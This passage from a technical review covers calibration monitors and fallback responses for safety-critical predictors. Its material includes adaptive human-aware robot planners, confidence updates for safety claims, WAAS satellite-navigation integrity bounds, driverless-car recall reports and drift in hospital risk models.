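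This is direct but narrow evidence that the response works. The 85 scenarios qualified because the alarm came at least 0.1 seconds before the calculated last chance to brake, so a high success rate mainly confirms that calculation. Chahine and colleagues have not yet tested braking at other times for comparison. They also allowed false alarms in up to 10% of harmless scenarios when they set the thresholds, and they did not report what braking would have done in those scenarios. The other cars never slow down or swerve, so an unnecessary stop could have put the model car in the path of one of them. A developer would need the total number of collisions across all 2,000 scenarios, with and without the response.

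The total should be reported with a count of how often the system used its fallback. Without that count, a system that is safe because it hardly moves would appear optimal, as *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) points out. *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) reports both for a learned power-grid controller that hands over to a conventional optimiser when its uncertainty is high. At one setting, the fallback rate was 61.5%, and the handovers removed 88.0% of the gap in constraint costs, a measure of violated operating limits. Handing over at random at the same rate would remove about 61.5% on average, so the uncertainty signal was useful. But at that setting a grid operator needs the conventional optimiser more than half the time, and so gains little from the learned controller.

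### Planners that adjust to people

Some planners respond to poor predictions continuously, without an alarm. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) introduced an influential version for a small drone flying near a walking person. The drone's planner treats the person as heading for a known goal, and a number, β, sets how closely the person's steps are expected to fit that assumption. The forecast is narrow when β is high and spreads in all directions when β is near zero.

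The drone updates its belief about β after every step. Suppose a high and a low value are equally likely at first, and the person then takes a step that has a probability of 5% under the high value and 20% under the low one. The probability of the high value falls from 50% to 20%, and a second such step lowers it to 6%. The forecast therefore widens after two surprising steps, whereas the coverage monitor needs about 51 predictions to detect the robot's drift to 0.4 m. An unnecessary detour does little harm, so the planner needs no limit on false alarms and can react this fast. It also gradually discounts old observations, which lets the forecast narrow again.

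Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them while a simulated drone flew to its goal. They compared the adaptive planner with two planners that kept β fixed, one at a high value and one at a low value.

- When people walked straight to a known goal, all three planners performed similarly.
- When people walked around a coffee spill that the drone didn't know about, the adaptive planner generally kept further away from them and also arrived sooner.
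- When people turned towards an unknown goal, the distances were similar, but the adaptive planner was several seconds faster.

At the spill, even the planner with permanently wide forecasts came closer to people than the adaptive one did. Serfling and colleagues also found an exception to the rule that wider uncertainty is safer. The study measured the smallest distance to the person, which reflects harm more directly than an alarm count does, but the people were recorded, so they couldn't react to the drone.

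*A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extended the approach to several robots and people. The forecasts were slow to compute, so the robots in early demonstrations moved slowly around at most two people. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) used a graphics processor to make 125 forecasts a second for one person, or 11 a second for five. A real robot drove among up to five people in a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room at up to 1.1 m/s.

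At first the robot was too cautious because the forecasts for several people filled most of the free space. Lu and colleagues therefore ruled out fast movement for anyone the camera showed standing still. This frees space but makes the forecast too narrow if that person suddenly walks off. They also reset the belief about a person whenever that person left a goal, which discards what the robot had learned about how predictable the person was. They observed near misses and attribute them to tracking errors and mismatches between the model and people's behaviour. They give no count of near misses and no comparison with a fixed forecast, so the experiment shows that the method runs on a real robot among people, but not that it makes the robot safer.

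### Updating confidence in a safety claim

A monitor's readings can also be used to update the safety case. In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues adjust the confidence in a claim according to readings from its safety performance indicator (SPI). Their example is a detector of traffic cones at road works. In tests before deployment, it found 2,334 of 2,440 cones, a recall of 95.66%.

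They divide confidence in the claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r successes and s failures, these are

belief = r/(r + s + 2), disbelief = s/(r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2).

The test results give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Herd and colleagues then add some uncertainty, because the test images may not represent the road well.

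During operation, the SPI monitor examines frames in separate windows of ten. A frame counts as a violation if the detector misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. Each window yields its own belief, disbelief and uncertainty by the same formulas, so a window with one violation has a disbelief of 1/12. The update has two steps:

1. It adds the window's successes and failures to the evidence for the claim, as an ordinary Bayesian update would.
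2. It moves part of the claim's belief to disbelief, in proportion to the disbelief in the window.

A window without violations skips the second step, so confidence grows gradually, but any violation reduces it immediately. If the share moved equals the window's disbelief and the developer adds no extra uncertainty at the start, a clean window raises belief by only 0.0002, while a window with one violation lowers it from 0.956 to 0.876. Counting alone would lower it by 0.0002 for the same violation. Regaining the lost belief takes about 440 clean windows.

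The penalty reveals sudden problems that a long record of successes would otherwise hide, much as healthy operation hides drift from a monitor that never restarts. But belief no longer approximates a success rate, because as evidence accumulates, each clean window adds less while each violation still removes the same share. If one frame in 100 is a violation, belief falls to about 0.09 after 10,000 frames, while counting would give 0.98. Even with a very good detector, the claim would eventually lose support unless the developer discounted old evidence or reset the claim. The rule also has no limit on false alarms.

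The SPI's threshold also allows a detector to miss 40% of the cones in every frame without ever triggering a violation, so belief in the claim rises even though recall is far below 95.66%. But if each frame contains only one cone, a single miss is a violation. If misses are independent, a detector that performs exactly as in the tests would then be penalized in about 36% of windows.

In the driving simulation, belief dropped after violations and then recovered slowly. A short night-time run left more uncertainty because it supplied little evidence. The simulator had the position of every cone, which a car on the road does not. Herd and colleagues did not connect the confidence to the car's behaviour, so the experiment did not measure harm or whether it was prevented. They suggest that operators act only when a drop persists, to avoid switching back and forth. The resulting delay is acceptable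 for decisions about retraining or deployment, but a car approaching road workers needs a faster response.

### Choosing a response

No experiment described here compares the main responses to a calibration alarm in the same system. The developer therefore has to work out which responses would lower the risk.

| Response | Lowers the risk if | Fails or does harm if |
|---|---|---|
| Inflate the stated standard deviation | the planner then keeps a large enough margin | the errors are rare and very large, or the planner dilutes the risk |
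| Slow down | the system then depends on shorter forecasts or makes smaller errors | the errors are the same at any speed |
| Stop | the system can stop somewhere safe | other traffic is approaching, or the system can't stop, like an aircraft |
| Hand over control | the person or controller taking over has enough time and better information | both rely on the same faulty estimate |
| Suspend the fleet | the fault affects many vehicles | the alarm is false, or people depend on the service for their safety |

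Inflation requires an estimate of the real errors. If the robot's real standard deviation is 0.4 m, an estimate from 50 comparisons is typically off by about 10%. An estimate of 0.36 m would leave a risk of about 1 in 106,000 per approach, nine times the limit. To be 95% confident that the figure is large enough, the developer would need to add about 20% to the estimate, which here typically means a margin of 2.3 m instead of 1.9 m. Inflation works poorly for rare errors. If the robot occasionally mistakes one shelf for another, even a doubled margin leaves a risk of about 1 in 460,000.

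Slowing down helps a car more than it helps this robot. A car that brakes at 7 m/s² after a half-second delay needs 2.5 seconds to stop from 50 km/h, but only 1.7 seconds from 30 km/h. At the lower speed, it can rely on shorter forecasts of where pedestrians will be, which are usually more accurate. The robot's position error may be the same at any speed, although worn tyres could slip less when it drives slowly. The developer would have to measure this reduction in slip before relying on it.

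For the robot, stopping away from the edge is the best first response because it doesn't require knowing how large the errors are. The developer can then measure the errors and let the robot continue with a larger margin. A car in traffic may have to slow down and widen its margins first, and stop only once it reaches a safe place.

Suspending a fleet needs stronger evidence than one robot's alarm, since a few false alarms are expected among 100 calibrated robots. To look for a shared fault, the developer can multiply the evidence values from all the robots, provided their outcomes are independent. If a software update lowered coverage to 78% on every robot, a newly started product of these values would detect the drop after about 51 comparisons on average, or about one from every second robot.

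### When recalibration resets the monitor

After increasing the stated uncertainty, the developer has to restart the monitor, because its evidence is about the old intervals. The restart can hide an incomplete repair. Suppose the developer raises the stated uncertainty from 0.3 m to 0.36 m, but the real uncertainty is 0.4 m. Coverage is then about 86%, which is in the blind range, where the monitor's evidence tends to shrink. The alarm would probably not return, but the remaining risk over 10,000 approaches would use up the whole allowance of 0.09 expected falls.

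This mistake is likely when the estimate includes old data. If the developer estimates the errors from the whole log, with 1,000 healthy comparisons and 50 after the drift, the result is 0.306 m, so the repair changes almost nothing. The estimate should use only comparisons made after the change began, and preferably new ones made after the alarm. The data should also match the conditions of later operation. *ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for language-model agents that predict when machines will need maintenance, was meant to escalate at most 5% of a healthy machine's time windows. It missed this target when its threshold was set from individual windows. When the threshold was set from whole machine histories, drawn from the same conditions as later operation, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 3.4%. For the robot, this means recalibrating on complete journeys over the floors where it will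 drive, including wet ones.

When the monitor restarts after a recalibration, the safety case must still count the risk the robot has already taken. Starting a new allowance each time would understate the total risk. With the restarted monitor (CUSUM) at a threshold of 1,000, detecting a drift to 0.4 m takes about 120 approaches, which adds 0.022 to the expected number of falls. Four such drifts use up nearly all of the allowance, even if every alarm meets its deadline and every repair is perfect.

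False alarms also need a limit shared across runs. For a monitor with a lifetime limit, the developer can double the threshold at each restart, using 40 for the first run, 80 for the second, 160 for the third, and so on. The false-alarm probabilities then add up to at most 5% over any number of restarts. Each doubling delays detection of a drift to 0.4 m by only about 12 predictions.

If PITMonitor restarts before the repair is complete, it will treat the remaining over-confidence as normal. Adaptive conformal prediction creates a related problem because it recalibrates after every outcome. The adjusted intervals return to about 90% coverage even if the underlying predictor keeps getting worse, so a coverage monitor that checks only those intervals may not raise an alarm. The developer should also monitor the original intervals and the size of the adjustment, and set a limit beyond which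 the robot stops instead of widening its margin again.

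## Records from deployed systems

In a deployed system, nobody controls the size of the mismatch, and a monitor can use only the outcomes that happen to occur. Satellite navigation for aircraft has a long public record of checking stated error bounds in operation. There is hardly any such record for learned predictors, such as the networks that forecast pedestrians' movements.

### How satellite navigation bounds its errors

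A GPS receiver calculates four unknowns, its three coordinates and the error of its own clock, so it needs signals from at least four satellites. Any additional signal lets it check whether the signals are consistent. Engineers call this check receiver autonomous integrity monitoring.

The warehouse robot could do something similar with two laser rangefinders. Suppose each measures the distance to the edge with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, and the robot uses their average.

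1. The robot compares the two readings. If both rangefinders work, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.14 m, so an alarm set at 0.62 m is false about once in 100,000 comparisons.
2. The developer works out how large an offset in one rangefinder could escape notice. An offset of 1.06 m triggers the alarm 99.9% of the time, and smaller offsets trigger it less often.
3. An offset of 1.06 m shifts the average by half as much, 0.53 m. The robot adds an allowance for ordinary noise and reports the total as its protection level, a bound on the position error that the check might miss.

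The integrity risk is the probability that the error exceeds the protection level without a timely warning. If an offset arises in one approach in 10,000 and the check misses at most one large offset in 1,000, this fault adds at most 1 in 10 million to the integrity risk of each approach. A GPS receiver repeats the calculation for each satellite and uses the worst case.

Aircraft that land in poor visibility need tighter bounds. In North America they can get them from the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) operates. Its ground stations stand at surveyed positions, so they can measure the errors in the satellite signals directly. WAAS broadcasts corrections, together with error bounds for each satellite and for the ionosphere, the charged upper layer of the atmosphere that delays the signals. The aircraft's receiver combines these bounds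 with its own noise into a vertical protection level:

VPL = 5.33 × √(Σ sᵢ²σᵢ²),

where σᵢ is the stated standard deviation for satellite i and sᵢ is the effect of an error in that signal on the calculated height. A normally distributed error exceeds 5.33 standard deviations about once in 10 million cases. For the most demanding type of approach, the receiver may use WAAS only while the vertical protection level is below 35 m and the horizontal one below 40 m.

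The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) gives a limit of 10⁻⁷ per approach for "hazardous misleading information". This occurs if the position error exceeds the protection level and WAAS does not correct this within 6.2 seconds.

### What the WAAS record can prove

WAAS's stated bounds are much wider than its errors. At Barrow in Alaska, 95% of vertical errors in the last quarter of 2025 were below 2 m, while the protection level was below 33.7 m 99% of the time. When the largest vertical error of the quarter occurred there, the protection level was 4.3 times as large, so the error was about 1.25 stated standard deviations. If the stated standard deviations were calibrated, about a fifth of Barrow's almost 8 million readings would have had errors larger than that. WAAS would therefore fail any two-sided calibration test. Its engineers made the bounds this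 wide intentionally, because the bounds must hold in the worst conditions.

When a solar storm disturbs the ionosphere, WAAS widens its bounds, and the service becomes unavailable for an approach if the protection levels then exceed the limit. This reduced coverage somewhere on most days of the quarter, usually in Canada. At Barrow the most demanding service was available 98.93% of the time. Widening the bounds is a fallback in the sense used for the robot, and pilots have other procedures when the service is unavailable.

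The FAA has recorded no hazardously misleading event since WAAS became available to the public in August 2000, but this record alone does not establish that the system meets the 10⁻⁷ limit. One site has been through about 5.3 million periods of 150 seconds since then, the length of an approach in the FAA's calculations. If these were independent approaches, the absence of events would show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1 in 1.8 million, which is almost six times the limit. Six independent sites with the same record would be enough to demonstrate the limit, and the FAA evaluated 41 sites in the latest quarter. However, the sites are not independent, because they share satellites and one storm can affect many of them at once. The claim of 10⁻⁷ therefore depends on the analysis of possible faults, and the record serves as a check on that analysis.

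Other organisations publish similar records. ESSP's *EGNOS Annual Performance Report 2025* (2026) covers the European counterpart of WAAS and gives its availability both with and without 13 to 17 October, because of an outage that month. GMV's *Integrity and Continuity Analysis for GPS* (2026), written under contract for the UK's aviation regulator, compares GPS with international requirements.

### Conditions that learned predictors lack

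Satellite navigation has useful redundancy because a receiver usually picks up signals from more satellites than it has unknowns to solve for, and a fault in one satellite's clock does not affect the others. A car may have several sensors that measure where a pedestrian is now, but none of them measures where the pedestrian will be in three seconds. The developer could compare forecasts from several neural networks, but networks trained on the same recordings tend to make the same mistakes and would then agree on a wrong forecast.

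Engineers also have a fault model for satellites, which lists what can go wrong, such as a drifting clock or faulty orbit data, and how often. In the rangefinder example, the figure of one offset in 10,000 approaches would have to come from such a model. Nobody has a comparable list for a network that forecasts traffic, because it can fail in any situation that was rare in the training data.

The factor of 5.33 also requires a stated error bound that holds far from the centre of the distribution. Satellite engineers can justify such a bound with physics, long measurement series and generous inflation. The forecast error when a pedestrian decides to turn back is of a different kind, and a wider normal distribution may describe it badly. Inflating forecast bounds as generously as WAAS inflates its own would also leave a car with nowhere to drive, as happened on a small scale to Lu and colleagues'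 robot.

The robot near the edge has an advantage over the car because it can measure its position in more than one way, and surveyed floor markers can do for it what the ground stations do for WAAS. But a calibration monitor is not equivalent to the WAAS checks, because it infers a problem from dozens of outcomes, whereas the ground stations can detect a large error in a single satellite's signal within seconds.

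### Recalls over wrong predictions

When a developer of driverless cars decides that its software has a safety defect, it has to file a recall report with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Several of these reports cite a wrong prediction of another road user's movement.

Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) comes closest to describing over-confidence. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a car in Las Vegas, without injuries. According to the report, if a car edged out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stopped, the software could make an "inaccurately confident prediction" that the car would pull out. The robotaxi planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time when the car stayed put. Zoox paused its driverless operations, found within two days that the problem occurred only above 40 mph,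 and resumed driving on slower roads. By 17 April it had updated the software on all 270 vehicles covered by the recall.

An onboard calibration monitor could hardly have prevented this collision. It could check its first three-second forecast only after three seconds, and at 40 mph the car travels 54 m in that time. With the braking figures used earlier, the car needs about 32 m to stop. At ten forecasts a second, fifty comparisons would take another five seconds, and they would overlap so much that they would count as far fewer independent ones. A planner such as Fisac and colleagues', which widens its forecast after two surprising steps, is better suited to an encounter this short.

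A monitor of the whole fleet might have found the problem before the collision, if similar cars had stopped in front of other Zoox vehicles without being hit. If the software had given a 95% probability that such cars would pull out, but only 70% did, a monitor testing for a rate of 70% would have raised an alarm after about a dozen independent encounters on average. Zoox would have had to group its predictions by this type of encounter in advance, because a dozen cars at driveways would barely change an average over all forecasts. Zoox doesn't report how many such encounters its fleet had.

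Some prediction failures appear very rarely in deployment records. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-072* (2022) describes a collision during a driverless car's left turn across oncoming traffic. An oncoming car was speeding in a lane reserved for right turns and buses, and the Cruise car predicted that it would turn right, into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked hard to avoid a head-on collision, but the other car went straight on and hit the Cruise car's rear side. Cruise counted one such incident in more than 123,560 driverless left turns of this type.

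If the software had assigned such an error a probability of 1 in a million per turn, the chance of at least one error in 123,560 turns would be about 12%. A monitor's evidence would reach only 3.4, far below the usual threshold of 20, even with the best alternative chosen in hindsight. If the software had assigned a probability of 1 in 10,000, the fleet would have had fewer errors than predicted. The incident was a reason to improve the predictor, as Cruise did, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the stated probabilities were right.

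In 2023 Cruise recalled 300 vehicles after one of them ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco. As the bus pulled out, its rear section hid its front section from the car. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* (2023) explains that the software assumed the front was still moving forward and the rear would follow, when the bus was in fact slowing down. The same assumption would also have misled a monitor that checked forecasts against the car's own tracking. The monitor would have compared the forecast for the hidden front section with the car's estimate of that section's movement, so the forecast would have appeared correct until the rear section visibly contradicted it.

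Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024) describes two collisions with one vehicle. On 11 December 2023 a Waymo car in Phoenix misjudged how a pickup being towed backwards and at an angle would move, and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo updated all 444 affected vehicles. A pooled monitor that treated the two errors as independent would have overstated the evidence, since both came from one unusual vehicle. After the first collision, a warning to other cars nearby would have been more useful than a statistic.

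The most recent report that mentions confidence, Avride's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E059* (2026), is less specific. It gives the cause as "inaccurate lateral maneuvers with high confidence", such as merging without leaving enough room for a car in the next lane, but doesn't specify whether the software mispredicted the other car or chose badly despite a good forecast. The case also differs from the others in its numbers. NHTSA's investigation cited 21 incidents over about five months in a fleet of 223 vehicles with safety drivers. Avride found the defect by reviewing these incidents along with near misses and disengagements of the automated system. If bad forecasts were responsible, a calibration monitor could perhaps have found this repeated pattern earlier.

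Braking too readily has also led to a recall. In April 2024, motorcycles rear-ended two Zoox test vehicles that had braked unnecessarily hard. Zoox reported that in one case the software had "incorrectly anticipated a collision". A one-sided monitor would not check for such errors, since they involve too much caution, and a fallback that brakes after every alarm could cause more of them.

Recall reports are a poor basis for estimating how often over-confidence occurs. They cover defects that came to light, usually after a collision, and omit the over-confident forecasts that happened to do no harm. Many recalls also have nothing to do with forecasting other people's movements:

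- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes.
- Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that drove into construction zones on freeways.
- Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns software that failed to detect heavy smoke.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that in late November Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes or failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A monitor of trajectory forecasts would not help with most of these defects.

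No developer of driverless cars appears to have published coverage figures for its forecasts on public roads, or a log of calibration alarms and what followed them. Some developers may run calibration monitors internally. Without published records, outsiders can't tell whether the monitors work, and a safety case that relies on one can't cite records from an earlier deployment.

### One detector, many situations

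Recorded road data can at least show how much a component's reliability varies between driving situations, which an overall average does not show. *CUBICS* proposes estimating reliability separately for each situation and updating the estimates with data from operation. The component could run in shadow mode, in which it processes real traffic without controlling the car. Herd, Kelly and Trapp tested the idea on 10,000 recorded images from BDD100K, a large collection of driving scenes, using a neural network that detects people and vehicles.

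Overall, the network found 65.3% of the people in the images. The table shows three of the situations behind this figure.

| Situation | People in the images | Found by the network | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 25% |
| All situations | 24,650 | 16,101 | 65% |

The estimates add one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the counts, so 5 out of 22 becomes 25% instead of 23%. Fewer than one in a thousand of the people appear in the foggy images, so the overall rate would have fallen by only 0.02 percentage points if the network had missed all 22.

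If the 22 detections in fog were independent, the true rate could be anywhere from 8% to 45%, still clearly below 65%. But they may not be independent, because several of these people may appear in the same image, where one patch of fog could hide them all. *CUBICS* treats this result as a reason to collect more data or to keep the car out of such conditions, which seems right with so few cases.

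The method depends on labelling the situations correctly. If someone mislabelled 1% of the people from clear days as foggy, then by the paper's formulas the estimate for fog would double to about 51%, and its stated uncertainty would fall from 0.083 to 0.03. Wrong labels can therefore make a dangerous situation look both safer and better tested. Dividing situations more finely helps to find weaknesses, but the number of combinations grows quickly, and the test data contained only one truck on a foggy night, which the network missed.

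*CUBICS* measures how often a detector finds people, not whether its stated uncertainty is right. It groups observations by situation, much as a calibration check groups predictions into bins. It also assumes that the failure rate in each situation stays fixed, and it gives old observations the same weight as new ones, so years of good results could hide a recent decline.

### Nine years of hospital predictions

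Medical researchers have been able to measure such declines because hospitals record what happened to their patients. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, built seven models that predict a patient's risk of kidney injury during a hospital stay. They trained the models on one year of admissions to US veterans' hospitals and tested them on admissions from the following nine years.

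The models remained about as good at ranking patients by risk, but their calibration got worse, and a hospital that tracked only the ranking would have missed this. They increasingly overpredicted injuries, mainly because injuries became less common. The regression models drifted most, while a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and a neural network drifted much less.

Drift of this type is far easier to detect than the failures behind the driving recalls. Suppose a model predicts an injury in 8% of patients but only 6.5% have one. After 5,000 admissions the shortfall is about 75 cases, or nearly four standard errors, and a large hospital system admits that many patients quickly. The error also develops over years, which leaves time to recalibrate. Overestimating risk was less dangerous than the robot's error because it leads mostly to unnecessary precautions. The study analysed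 old records, so it shows that calibration drifts in practice but not that an alarm would have improved care at the time.
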